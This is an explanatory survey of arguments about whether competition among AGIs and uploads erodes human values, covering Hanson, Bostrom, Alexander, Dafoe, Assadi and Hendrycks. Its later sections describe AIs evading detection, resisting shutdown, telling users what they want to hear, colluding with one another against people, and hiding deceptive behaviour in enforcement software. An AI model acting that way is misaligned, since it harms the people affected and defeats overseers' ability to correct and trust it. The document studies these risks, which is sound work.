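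Christiano worried less about two other items on the list. One was that values change between generations, which he found easier to accept because his own generation had replaced earlier ones. The other was that some civilizations like ours might be simulated, which could change the best strategy in ways he could not predict. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published another list of possible failures in 2025.

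Christiano concluded that the assumption is not strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. Twenty-three forum readers gave probabilities that he was right about this, ranging from 5% to 75% with a median of 28%.

Wei Dai questioned whether an AI that stays under human control could match one that plans freely. Christiano wanted AI systems to serve what users would want in the short term if they thought carefully, including staying informed and in control. Such an AI could gather resources useful for many goals and ask its users later what to do with them. Wei Dai objected that the users might not recognize which resources would matter. Christiano replied that if users expected other agents' resources to prove more useful, their AI would do better by gathering the same kind. Wei Dai compared such a user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may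 know that the opponent is taking better positions but can respond only by handing every move to an AI that plays to win.

If the assumption holds, premise 1 fails in the sense that matters, because agents with different values can grow equally fast. Christiano also pointed out that a large majority could stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. Premise 4, that nothing holds back the fastest growers, would then be false.

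### From space to an economy on Earth

Shulman's race ends when the probes arrive at the last reachable galaxies. Competition among AGIs on Earth has no obvious end point. New inventions keep opening new markets, so another year of investment may always bring an advantage. Once a patient group started spending, it would lose share to any rival that kept reinvesting. To spend safely, it would need secure property or an agreement about growth.

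Some spending cannot wait, because people need food and land throughout the competition, but this may matter less than it seems. Suppose two groups of AGIs start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other supports a human population at a fixed yearly cost of 1% of its starting wealth. The second group falls behind, but its wealth never drops below 90% of its rival's, because the returns on a tenth of its starting wealth cover that cost indefinitely. Christiano similarly expected spending on the present to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage.

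That result depends on high returns. If both groups earned only 1% a year, the same cost would take all of the second group's income, and the group would never grow. AGIs living on wages as low as those in Hanson's model could not support humans at all.

Developers on Earth also have reasons to keep changing AI systems. Fixed instructions are practical for probes if their builders have little left to invent, but a company that froze its AGI's design while others kept improving theirs would probably lose customers. Encryption and error correction protect against accidental changes, but a company that improves its AGI changes it on purpose, and each version may have slightly different values.

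Short distances do give agents on Earth one advantage over settlers in different galaxies. They can watch their rivals and respond quickly, so a majority with good values could ban a ruthless strategy before it spread. Patience alone would not be enough, because the majority would also have to monitor compliance and enforce the ban.

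## Whether a world at subsistence would be bad: the debate of 2009 to 2016

If patience fails and nobody enforces a ban on ruthless growth, competition may leave most minds with only enough income to stay alive or keep running. Between 2009 and 2016, Hanson, Bostrom and the blogger Scott Alexander each described such a world, and they largely agreed about how it could come about. Hanson thought its inhabitants could have good lives, while Bostrom feared that they might be miserable or have no experiences at all. Alexander expected competition to destroy everything people care about.

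### The dream time

In the blog essay *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argued that present wealth is a temporary exception. If income per head doubled only once a century for a million years, it would double 10,000 times, growing by a factor with about 3,000 digits. The number of atoms in our galaxy has only about 70 digits. Income growth must therefore almost stop at some point. Unless a strong central power prevents it, groups with large families will then grow faster than the economy and bring income per head back near subsistence.

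Hanson took his title from the "dreamtime" of Aboriginal Australian belief. He thought people today suffer little for false beliefs, or for values that leave them with fewer descendants, because wealth protects them from their mistakes and the world changes too fast for selection to correct them. His example in *Future Fertility*, like Bostrom's, was small families in rich countries.

He expected our distant descendants to resemble hunter-gatherers in some ways, with slow growth, scattered cultures and habits well suited to their surroundings. They would be poor but "basically happy". He also imagined them telling tragedies about people of our time who foresaw this future with horror and tried in vain to prevent it.

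The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson made the future sound worse than it would be. He pointed out on Econlib (2009) that people who had small families but replaced themselves would lose only their share of the population. He also warned against reading too much into the word "subsistence". It means that the average person can afford to raise only two children, who might still have wonderful art, science and entertainment. As these got cheaper relative to children, anyone willing to forgo a child could buy an enormous amount of fun.

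This works well for people who own something, but less well for uploads that live on their wages. Even free entertainment takes time, and an upload has to pay for its hardware while it relaxes. Suppose an upload costs $24 a day to run. If it works 12 hours a day, it needs $2 an hour to break even. A rival that works 16 hours a day at the same quality needs only $1.50. If competition from such rivals pushes the wage down to $1.50, the first upload has to work longer, draw on savings or stop running.

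### Poor uploads with good lives

Hanson accepted this and still defended the result. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems". Most are copies of a few very productive people. They earn subsistence wages and work most of their waking hours, but Hanson expected them to find their lives worth living.

Hanson gave several of his reasons in *Superintelligence 18* (2015), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Most people who have ever lived were poor, and he denied that a typical poor person lived like a slave. He also argued that uploads would escape much of what makes poverty painful, since they would feel no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted to, and their simulated bodies and homes would look luxurious to us. Long hours would bother them less than they bother most people today, because employers would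 copy workers who do well on such a schedule.

One reader replied that pleasant surroundings and freedom from pain can add only so much to a life. Another expected uploads that enjoyed their surroundings to lose their jobs to uploads that didn't care about surroundings and gave the work their whole attention. Hanson answered that the surroundings could be luxurious as long as they didn't distract the workers.

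A harder problem for Hanson is that selection favors uploads that agree to be copied at low wages. An upload might agree to a miserable life because it does not identify with its copies, as one reader suggested, or because it greatly values having work. A large number of copies would therefore be no evidence that they were happy. However, selection also shaped the human capacity for contentment, and few people conclude that human contentment is worthless. If an upload does feel well, the origin of the feeling seems a poor reason to ignore it. Someone who thinks a good life also requires friendship or art can still object that the upload lacks those things.

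Hanson also cared about how many lives there would be. When a reader proposed abundance for all, he replied that this would require strict limits on population growth, and so would deny existence to everyone who might otherwise have lived. Suppose the same resources can support either one upload with 100 times a subsistence income or 100 uploads at subsistence. If each of the 100 has a life even a tenth as good as the rich upload's, their lives together contain ten times as much welfare. This counts in favor of the crowded world only if creating an additional happy being makes the world better, and philosophers disagree about that. Many reject adding up welfare across lives in this way because it implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

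In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson admitted that his 2009 essay had not considered how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be. So a world can be tolerable for those born into it even if the change is terrible for the generations that live through it.

### What owners would want from their workers

In Bostrom's 2004 essay, uploads make most of the damaging choices themselves, by selling their leisure or outsourcing parts of their minds. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014) adds employers and investors who decide which minds to copy, how long to run them and perhaps how they feel.

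Owners might run short-lived copies, as Shulman had described, but they might also choose minds that like serving them. Bostrom thought such workers could resemble slaves even if nobody legally owned them. Hanson found it fanciful that anyone would look for workers willing to hand over all their pay, since workers near subsistence have almost nothing to spare. But his reply concerns wages, and an owner could benefit from obedience in other ways.

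Bostrom treated the workers' happiness as an open question. In a passage that the website Qualia Computing reprinted in 2017 as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, he warned readers not to imagine how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their loved ones again. Uploads might feel different, because engineers could adjust their moods directly. In a free market, the owners would choose whichever mood made workers most productive.

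That mood might be cheerful. Most people today report being fairly happy, which suggests that moderate happiness was useful to our ancestors. But Bostrom suggested that cheerfulness, like art, may have evolved partly to signal that a person was healthy and well liked. Employers who could inspect workers directly might have no use for cheerfulness, and an anxious worker who made fewer mistakes might earn them more. Bostrom claimed only that nobody can rule this out.

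Hanson's evidence about poor people in the past cannot settle this, because no past employer could set a worker's mood. But Hanson assumed in *The Age of Em* that engineers could copy brains long before they understood them well enough to make more than small changes. If so, uploads would keep roughly the feelings of the people they were copied from, and employers could choose only among existing personalities. Both writers could be right about different periods. Hanson thought the age of uploads might last only a year or two of calendar time, though fast uploads would experience it as much longer. Bostrom was also concerned with what came after.

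The same difference in timing affects the dispute over consciousness. If a faithful copy of a human brain is conscious, so are nearly all the workers in Hanson's book. Bostrom's fear of a society without consciousness, which he now called "a Disneyland with no children", applies later, once engineers can rebuild minds from scratch.

The case for Hanson's optimism is that the only highly capable minds we know of are conscious. Consciousness may come with certain kinds of thinking, in which case no efficient competitor could do without it. The case for Bostrom's worry is that every general intelligence we know of came from a single line of descent, so the examples are not independent. Neither argument is strong, and wages would not show whether a worker is conscious, because an unconscious machine that did the same work would earn the same.

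### Humans who live on capital

Even a world of unconscious workers might contain people who benefit from their work. In chapter 11, Bostrom noted that about 30% of the world's income had long gone to the owners of capital and about 70% to workers. Machines are capital, so if they did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. If people still owned the machines, humanity as a whole could become extremely rich without earning any wages.

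But people could also multiply until each had little. Bostrom described a possible future in which most humans are idle and poor, living on small savings or state support and unable to afford the medicine and entertainment that advanced technology offers. *Superintelligence 18* called this possible but not especially likely. People who held some investments would do well unless they lost much of their property to theft or trickery, or their numbers grew enormously.

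In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Wei Dai asked Hanson why he made predictions about median income, which is what the person in the middle earns, rather than average income. Hanson replied that theory gives clearer predictions about medians. Wei Dai gave the example of a world where one individual has half the income and everyone else lives at subsistence. The median is then at subsistence, but that individual has vast resources for other purposes, such as preserving wild nature.

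A proposal in the reading group shows how this could happen without any theft. A reader suggested treating each person and all of that person's copies as a single unit, with a fixed number of votes, a basic income and responsibility for supporting its own members. Suppose there are 100 such units, and each has enough income to run 1,000 uploads at subsistence. If 99 of them keep ten members each and one makes as many copies as it can afford, the totals are:

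| | Units that limit copying | Unit that copies freely |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uploads | 990 | 1,000 |
| Income of each, compared with subsistence | 100 times | 1 times |
| Share of all income | 99% | 1% |

In this world, slightly more than half of all uploads live at subsistence and receive only 1% of the income. Hanson's prediction about the median is correct, but there is still plenty of income to spend on values that take resources to pursue.

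Other readers pointed out that units limiting copying would have to defend themselves against rivals that spent more on competition. The reader who made the proposal had assumed that a single power, in effect a singleton, would enforce the law.

The blog post *Moloch*, by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a world in which humans own the capital and the workers are not conscious. Nobody in that world suffers from the workers' low pay, and a little coordination among the owners could make the outcome much better. Armstrong's case depends on the owners keeping control of their capital. If they lose it, the result is Bostrom's uninhabited world.

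### Giving up a value for an advantage

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made the argument much more general. Following a poem by Allen Ginsberg, Alexander used the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for situations that harm everyone although nobody wants them. In one of his examples, rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until food is scarce. A sect then gives up art to search for more food, and after some generations no artists are left.

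The general pattern has four steps:

1. Agents compete for something, such as food, customers or votes.
2. Some of them find that they can do better by giving up another value.
3. The others do the same, or lose and disappear.
4. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the value.

Alexander applied the pattern to arms races, farming, cancer and corporate subsidies, among other things. Not all of these involve selection. States in an arms race may go on wanting peace and could disarm if they trusted one another, while the island has no artists left who might agree to bring art back. (Carlsmith later charged the essay with merging two problems.)

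Alexander named four restraints to explain why people still have art, leisure and love if the pattern is so common. He thought technology would weaken each of them.

One is surplus resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thought humanity was living in a similar period of surplus, and he adopted Hanson's phrase "dream time" for it. Minds that can be copied could use up the surplus very quickly.

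Physical limits are another restraint. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work from them, so even a purely greedy owner stops short of the greatest possible cruelty. This limit does not apply to machines, which need neither food nor sleep. Human reproduction is also slow, and children do not always follow their parents. Alexander discussed Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favors very large families. Its supporters calculated that if they started at 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. But they acknowledged that about 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate the movement would shrink, a restraint that exact copying would remove.

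Competition can also serve human values directly. A coffee plantation has to make coffee that customers like and offer conditions that workers will accept. This protection fails when customers cannot detect a harmful pesticide, or when robots can pick the coffee. If people had neither wages nor capital, companies would have no reason to please them as workers or as customers.

The last restraint is coordination through governments, professional codes, friendships and other institutions that can punish people for breaking an agreement. Technology helps people organize, but Alexander worried that it also creates ways to trade that nobody can trace or stop. A superintelligence might have more power than everyone else combined, in which case no agreement among the others could bind it.

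Alexander concluded that only a single superintelligence sharing human values could keep competition from destroying them. He saw Hanson's future of competing uploads as a nightmare. Bostrom had discussed leaving a small part of the universe for humans even if machines took the rest. Alexander replied that blind competition would not leave humans "even one lousy galaxy", because nobody would be able to make that bargain.

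This last step goes further than his examples do. The rats have no property and no means of defense, whereas settlers who are hard to attack might keep a galaxy even if everyone around them wanted it. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, faulted him for apparently assuming that people are completely selfish. If they are only 95% selfish, it argued, niceness can win. A little unselfishness helps with many traps people face now. One reader of Alexander's essay noted, for example, that scientists could gradually raise standards by praising colleagues slightly stricter than average, without all changing at once. Unselfishness helps less with selection over many generations, which would tend to remove it if it put those who had it at a disadvantage.

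### Whose values should count

In a later reply, Hanson wrote that Alexander had expressed terror of competition but had not shown that it would destroy all value. Life on Earth has competed for about four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion. Hanson judged that the lives of those animals, and of humans, had on average been worth living. Bostrom's warning about observation selection effects does not fully answer Hanson's argument, because observers could have evolved even if nearly all lives were miserable. But people dispute whether most animals' lives are worth living, and none of those animals competed with anything that could redesign minds.

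Hanson accepted that values would change. He imagined descendants who communicate mostly by text and lose interest in music but enjoy other arts, and he did not find this terrible. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compared critics of an upload world to parents thinking of disowning their children. Foragers despised farmers' ways, and farmers despised those of industrial society, but few people today think those ancestors should have prevented their descendants from existing. Hanson argued that before rejecting the uploads, people should learn what uploads enjoy and what they would criticize about us. If someone did this and still rejected them, he said he could not confidently call that person wrong.

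This is a good argument against treating every unfamiliar custom as a loss. It is weaker for larger changes, because farmers and factory workers kept friendship, jokes and love for their children. The uploads' own approval also has limited weight if competition removed everyone who would have disapproved, though the same is true of our approval of ourselves, because selection shaped our values too. But Alexander's side can try to protect friendship or consciousness without claiming that present values are uniquely correct or proving that every possible successor would agree.

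The worse the future that competition would produce, the more risk is worth taking to prevent it. Hanson feared that a single ruling AI could decay, destroy civilization or prevent it from expanding, and thought that risking this could make sense only if every alternative had almost no value. Suppose a single AI would produce a future worth 100 if it worked and nothing if it failed. If competition would produce a future worth 50, creating the single AI is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. If competition would produce a future worth 1, any chance above 1% is enough. The competitive future would lose little value if only musical taste changed, but almost all of it if workers were no longer conscious, unless human owners were still there to enjoy what the workers produced.

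## Three conditions that could stop the competition: work of 2020 to 2023

Hanson and Alexander argued mainly about how bad a competitive future would be. Between 2020 and 2023, AI governance researchers asked what it would take to prevent competition from determining the future.

### Value erosion

Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, started from races between AI developers in *AI Governance* (2020). A developer that expects a large reward for finishing first has a reason to neglect safety. Dafoe pointed out that competitors have the same reason to sacrifice anything else people value when it gets in the way of performance and the stakes are high. His present-day examples were privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he thought, competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that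 lock in bad values. He called this value erosion and counted it among the ways humanity could permanently lose much of its potential.

Dafoe's term covers both decision-makers who give up a value under pressure and populations in which the people who hold that value become fewer. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a fitter group eventually forces the others to adopt its ways or takes their resources. Both can happen without anyone acting maliciously or making a mistake. Dafoe compared such risks to the harms of the combustion engine, including urban sprawl and climate change, which are hard to blame on any one person.

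One objection is that people have become richer and freer during two centuries of fierce competition. In a handbook chapter, *AI Governance* (2022), Dafoe replied that this may have depended on the value of human labor. Industrial machines made workers more productive, and states grew stronger by having educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could end this if it replaces workers and lets governments manage without their citizens' support. Dafoe's reason for doubt is more specific than Bostrom's warning that past progress may have been luck, because Dafoe identifies what would have to change. His argument does not establish that every value people hold would then decline.

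Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also described how competition could kill people outright. They expected any powerful AI system to be followed quickly by many, because its owners could sell copies and other groups would try to reproduce it. Companies might then hand over more and more of their operations to AI until some ran without people. If such companies could together mine, manufacture and trade without human help, people would have nothing left to bargain with. The companies might then make the Earth uninhabitable by producing waste or consuming resources. No one would be responsible for making this economy safe, because no one would have designed it as a whole. Critch and Krueger left out futures in which humans survive but do not flourish, partly to avoid a debate about which futures count as bad.

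### The problem of building successors

Value erosion would end if an agent's values stopped affecting how fast it grows. Christiano and Shulman expected patient agents to come close to this. One essayist, however, saw a more than 30% chance that competition would keep shaping values indefinitely. The main reason was that agents have to build successors, and some values make this harder than others.

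An AGI that wants its values to last has to check that each improved version still holds them, a step that an AGI content with any powerful successor can skip. Suppose each redesign doubles an AGI's resources, and careless AGIs finish one every ten months while careful ones take eleven. After 110 months, a careless AGI has doubled its resources eleven times and a careful one ten times, so if they started equal, the careless one has twice as much. After about 92 years, the careless one is ten doublings ahead and has roughly a thousand times as much.

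The careless AGIs do not preserve their original values either, since their successors may want quite different things. Instead, a willingness to let values change spreads. Selection also favors faithful copying to some extent, because agents that copy their values more faithfully have descendants more like themselves. The essayist concluded that selection would favor an intermediate degree of faithfulness, depending on conditions. That degree might be too low for any AGI to carry human values through a long series of redesigns.

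A commenter objected that checking mostly has to be done only once. An AGI that has worked out how to pass on its goals can use the same theory for later upgrades, and it has every reason to do so because a hostile successor would be a disaster. The essayist replied that checking may get harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligence could probably check a human-sized mind in minutes, but perhaps not another superintelligence. The handicap of having good values shrinks toward the tiny figure Shulman calculated for space probes if the commenter is right, but it never goes away if the essayist is right, in which case patience alone cannot protect those values.

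Continuing change would also make it harder for anyone to lock in a terrible goal. The essayist guessed that a future run by AIs with shifting values would be about a tenth as good as one where humans stayed in control.

### Evolutionary futures and the rise of farming

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), by Guive Assadi, a researcher at the center Dafoe had founded, examines what could stop the competition. Assadi used the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen".

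The people whose choice matters are those who hold power before competition shapes the world. Later inhabitants might approve of their world, but competition could have shaped their preferences. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied still counts as a choice if the main powers could have agreed to it in advance. Competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election, is also compatible with a chosen future. Assadi left open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

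His historical example is the rise of farming. Farming fed more people on the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers for land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. Stone Age people had no way to decide jointly about this change.

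Assadi offered this as a plausible reading of the evidence, since early farmers left no account of what people wanted. If it is right, competition has already changed how almost the whole species lives without anyone choosing the result. That result was not permanent, because industry later transformed farming societies. Assadi suggested two ways a future change could last longer. Invention might eventually stop, leaving whatever practices were then most competitive in place indefinitely. Or competition might change what the main decision-makers want, so that even if they later gained the power to choose the future, they would choose a different one than they would have before.

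He then named three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Any one might be enough, but none guarantees success. For example, a world government could have the power to restrain competition and fail to use it.

### World government

A world government could forbid unwanted practices that bring an economic or military advantage. This is close to Bostrom's case for a singleton, but Assadi asked how likely such a government was to form. No state has ever ruled everyone, though political units have grown from small bands to large states, which might suggest that a world state comes next. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time that the Earth can still support life.

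States might gradually give up their powers by consent, as the American states did when they replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with a stronger constitution. Or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of economic growth. Assadi noted that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggested that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%.

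The British example supports a somewhat smaller figure. Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 76% of world output, but reaching 95% would require a gain of more than 100-fold. Economic size also may not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make it very dangerous to attack.

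### Coordination without a central power

Assadi's model for multilateral coordination is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom had studied. In the 1970s, each fisher there had a reason to catch as much as possible, although overfishing would hurt them all. They solved the problem without an outside authority:

1. They agreed on a list of licensed fishers.
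2. They divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that nobody interfered with anyone else.
3. They drew lots for their starting spots.
4. Each day, everyone moved over by one spot, so they all had a turn at every place.

The rules were easy to enforce because anyone who broke them had to fish in another person's spot, and that person would notice. Limits on growth would be harder for AGIs to enforce on one another, because an AGI that secretly reinvested more than it had agreed to would not visibly displace any one neighbor. An AGI might also multiply quickly by copying itself, which a fisher could not do.

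Assadi drew on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain why larger bargains fail. Suppose two AGIs dispute resources worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and both know that the first would win 60% of the time. Fighting is then worth 50 to the first AGI and 30 to the second. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the first more than 50 and less than 70.

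Private information can prevent such a deal. If the first AGI believes it would win 80% of the time, it will demand at least 70. If the second believes its own chance is 60%, it will demand at least 50, and the demands add up to more than 100. Sharing all their evidence might bring the estimates together, but it could also expose weaknesses to attack. For example, the United States might want to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without revealing where they are. Dafoe's 2022 chapter treats this conflict between transparency and security as a central obstacle to controlling military AI.

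A separate problem is that the two AGIs may be unable to commit to an agreement. They may agree on the odds and divide the resources 60 to 40, but the one with the larger share then becomes stronger and may demand more. Unlike businesses, rival powers have no court that can enforce their agreements.

### Verification, escrow and enforcement machines

Technology might let rivals reveal only what a bargain requires. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Rivals might someday use such methods to confirm how strong their positions are without exposing the details. Reliable lie detectors could help human leaders prove their resolve. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi also suggested neutral weapons inspectors whom all sides would trust as much as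 they trust the Red Cross.

Escrow could help parties commit to an agreement. Each party deposits money with a third party and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. Researchers had proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi pointed to a similar arrangement after the Iranian Revolution. The United States and Iran had broken off relations, but they used a pool of frozen Iranian assets to settle most of the claims against both countries.

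A deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. If cheating brings a gain of 5 and inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, the deposit has to exceed 20. Deposits could work for small violations, such as exceeding a yearly limit on growth, but they would work poorly if one violation could win control of most of the world's resources. No party could deposit enough to match that gain, and the winner might seize the deposits.

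Rivals might instead build a machine together and give it the power to enforce their agreement. This would work only if neither side could tamper with the machine. Assadi draws this warning from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. In the 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, contestants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to compare measurements of an object with those of a trusted reference and report whether the object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it examined, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A country could have used the program to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

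Some programming languages let people prove what a program will do, and such a proof might have exposed the trick. But the parties to a treaty could still misunderstand what they had proved. Hall and others had hoped that AGIs would earn trust by showing one another their code. Assadi replied that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their own brains. The contest does not rule out jointly built enforcement machines, because future inspectors will have better tools. But so will designers of deceptive software, and nobody knows which side will gain more.

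Dafoe gave further reasons to expect trouble. Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate, the technology has spread widely, and software is harder to observe than a nuclear test. AI's military value may also keep rising with each advance, whereas a country with 299 warheads gains little from one more.

Greater wealth could make agreements easier, because the parties would have less to gain from fighting. Someone who owns $1,000 might accept a 40% risk of death for a 60% chance of doubling it, but few people would take that risk to turn $1 billion into $2 billion. Assadi noted that this depends on present human psychology. Agents that want only to expand may value the second billion as much as the first, and competition is expected to favor such agents.

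He also considered whether people's moral views would converge as they learned more. If everyone cared about the same outcome, no one would gain by sacrificing it for a private advantage. In the interview, though, he said he doubted this would happen.

### Defensive advantage

If nobody can successfully attack anyone else, each power can ignore its competitors and still keep what it has. Assadi's example is the foragers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers from most good land on the continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the more remote islands, so the islanders could keep a way of life that would have lost in direct competition with farming.

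Space might offer similar protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. Long before that, distance might make defense much easier than attack. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith guessed that there is perhaps an 80% chance that defense has the advantage in space. Assadi considered the balance unclear even for the very long run.

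Defensive advantage helps only those who already have something to defend, so groups whose values slow their growth might first have to compete at full strength, like Shulman's Eudaimonians. A secure border also does not stop selection inside it. If one group of AGIs within a territory copies itself faster than the others, the territory still needs a law or an agreement that limits copying, and someone to enforce it. Defensive advantage lets a local authority protect its inhabitants' values in this way without being defeated by rivals.

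### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi could not see how people would avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed. If there is no other escape, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

This is a lower bound because an evolutionary future could happen even if one of the conditions held. With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 21%. For the result to be below 1% with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 0.21, which means being about 79% confident that each condition would hold even if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi used the formula to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, and did not offer an estimate.

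The invented numbers also matter for the choice between one AGI and many. If a plan for many AGIs excludes any world government, the first probability becomes 1 and the lower bound rises from 21% to 30%. Supporters of such a plan have to rely on coordination or defense to stop the competition. They could reply that a world government has its own dangers, but those dangers do not make an evolutionary future less likely.

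The word "given" matters because the conditions affect one another. If states cannot agree to form a world government, that is some evidence that they will not manage strong coordination either. But if no one conquers the world, the reason may be that defense is easy, which makes the third condition more likely. Multiplying separate estimates could therefore give a result that is too high or too low.

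The formula also assumes that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance that either happens, the overall lower bound falls from 21% to about 17%.

### Whether there is another escape

Competition might favor what people would have chosen anyway, as it may with honesty. Assadi was mainly interested in whether people have the power to choose, but his definition of an evolutionary future also requires that almost no one would have chosen the result. So a future that competition happened to make attractive would not be evolutionary, even if none of the three conditions held. Dafoe's account of the past two centuries shows that competition can reward things people want, but he also explains why this might stop.

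Selection might also be too weak to matter, as Shulman argued for space probes. That depends on how much agents must give up to preserve the value through each redesign. If they must keep giving up a lot, as the essayist feared, the value could still disappear. Patience does not clearly solve the problem either, because patient agents still need a secure defense or an agreement before they can safely start spending.

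The conditions might also work in succession. Suppose an agreement collapses after a century, but by then defense has become easy enough to protect everyone. Together, the two conditions could have prevented an evolutionary future even though neither lasted the whole time. So a condition that eventually fails should not automatically count as a failure in Assadi's formula, because it may only have to last until another can take over.

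Together these possibilities cast doubt on the premise that there is no other escape, but they do not make the argument worthless. If people have a 30% chance of avoiding an evolutionary future when all three conditions fail, the bound of 21% falls to about 15%. It falls below 1% only if that chance exceeds 95%. Someone who believes that competition nearly always rewards what people value could reach a figure that low, but they would need evidence for that belief.

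Assadi was also unsure how much anyone could do. He measured the tractability of value erosion by how much an effort to prevent it would lower its probability. If the best effort lowered the probability from 21% to 20%, the tractability would be only one percentage point. He thought multilateral coordination might be more promising than promoting a world government, which might make global tyranny more likely. Dafoe thought the slow pace of value erosion could give people time to notice it and respond, but he warned that a gradual loss might never attract enough attention.

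## Whether natural selection is already shaping AI systems: the dispute since 2023

Assadi and Dafoe wrote mainly about competition among states, companies and future powers. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that ordinary competition between AI developers is enough for natural selection to act on AI systems, and that it will probably favor selfish ones. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and can breed them to be docile. In 2026, three specialists in evolution and AI warned that this breeding could give way to evolution that nobody controls.

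### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks based *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had formulated:

1. Variation: members of a population differ from one another.
2. Retention: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software, and Hendrycks expected AI development to meet them easily. Companies, armies and private users adapt models to different purposes, which creates variation. Developers reuse the data, designs and training methods that worked last time, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Customers keep some products and drop others, and rivals imitate whatever sells. Microsoft, for example, gave up Internet Explorer, and its Edge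 browser now uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

Yudkowsky had used Price's equation to argue that selection can be too weak to matter. Hendrycks cited the same equation to show that selection requires only some resemblance between generations, not exact copying. Both points are correct, so a population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still hardly change.

The conditions also don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks argued that selfish ones would. He called behavior selfish if it spreads an AI's own design at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. He imagined some companies telling their AIs never to break the law and others telling theirs not to get caught. An AI told only not to get caught has more options, so it does slightly better whenever an undetected crime brings an advantage. Similarly, people are less likely to shut down an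 AI if switching it off would disrupt their work. An AI may also learn to tell users what they already believe, because users reward answers that seem true to them.

Suppose AIs with the weaker rule start as 1% of the population and spread 1% faster per generation. They would make up half of it after about 460 generations, which takes about 38 years if a generation lasts a month and 15 months if it lasts a day. Hendrycks stressed that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AIs could go through far more of them than animals do.

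Animals and people often help one another, so Hendrycks considered whether the same mechanisms would make AIs kind to people. Reciprocity works only as long as people have something to offer in return. Another mechanism is kin selection, in which help for relatives spreads if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the one who gets help and *c* is the cost to the helper. Two exact copies of an AI have an *r* of 1, so any help that brings more benefit than cost can spread among them. Between an AI and a person, *r* is close to zero, and almost no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks therefore expected AIs to cooperate with one another and leave people out. He thought advanced AIs might also become more moral, but only if moral truths exist, favor humans and motivate the AIs that discover them.

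He took the argument furthest when he discussed AIs that can edit their own values. He expected the most competitive ones to end up valuing fitness itself, because any other value would be a handicap, and he called this "fitness convergence". This is an extreme form of the objection to many AGIs. Shulman's Eudaimonians are a counterexample, because agents who postpone their other goals can compete at almost no disadvantage.

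Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker than his theory. He argued that competition had already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read, while modern systems learn in ways their makers cannot fully understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that selection favors selfishness, because people chose the newer designs for what they could do.

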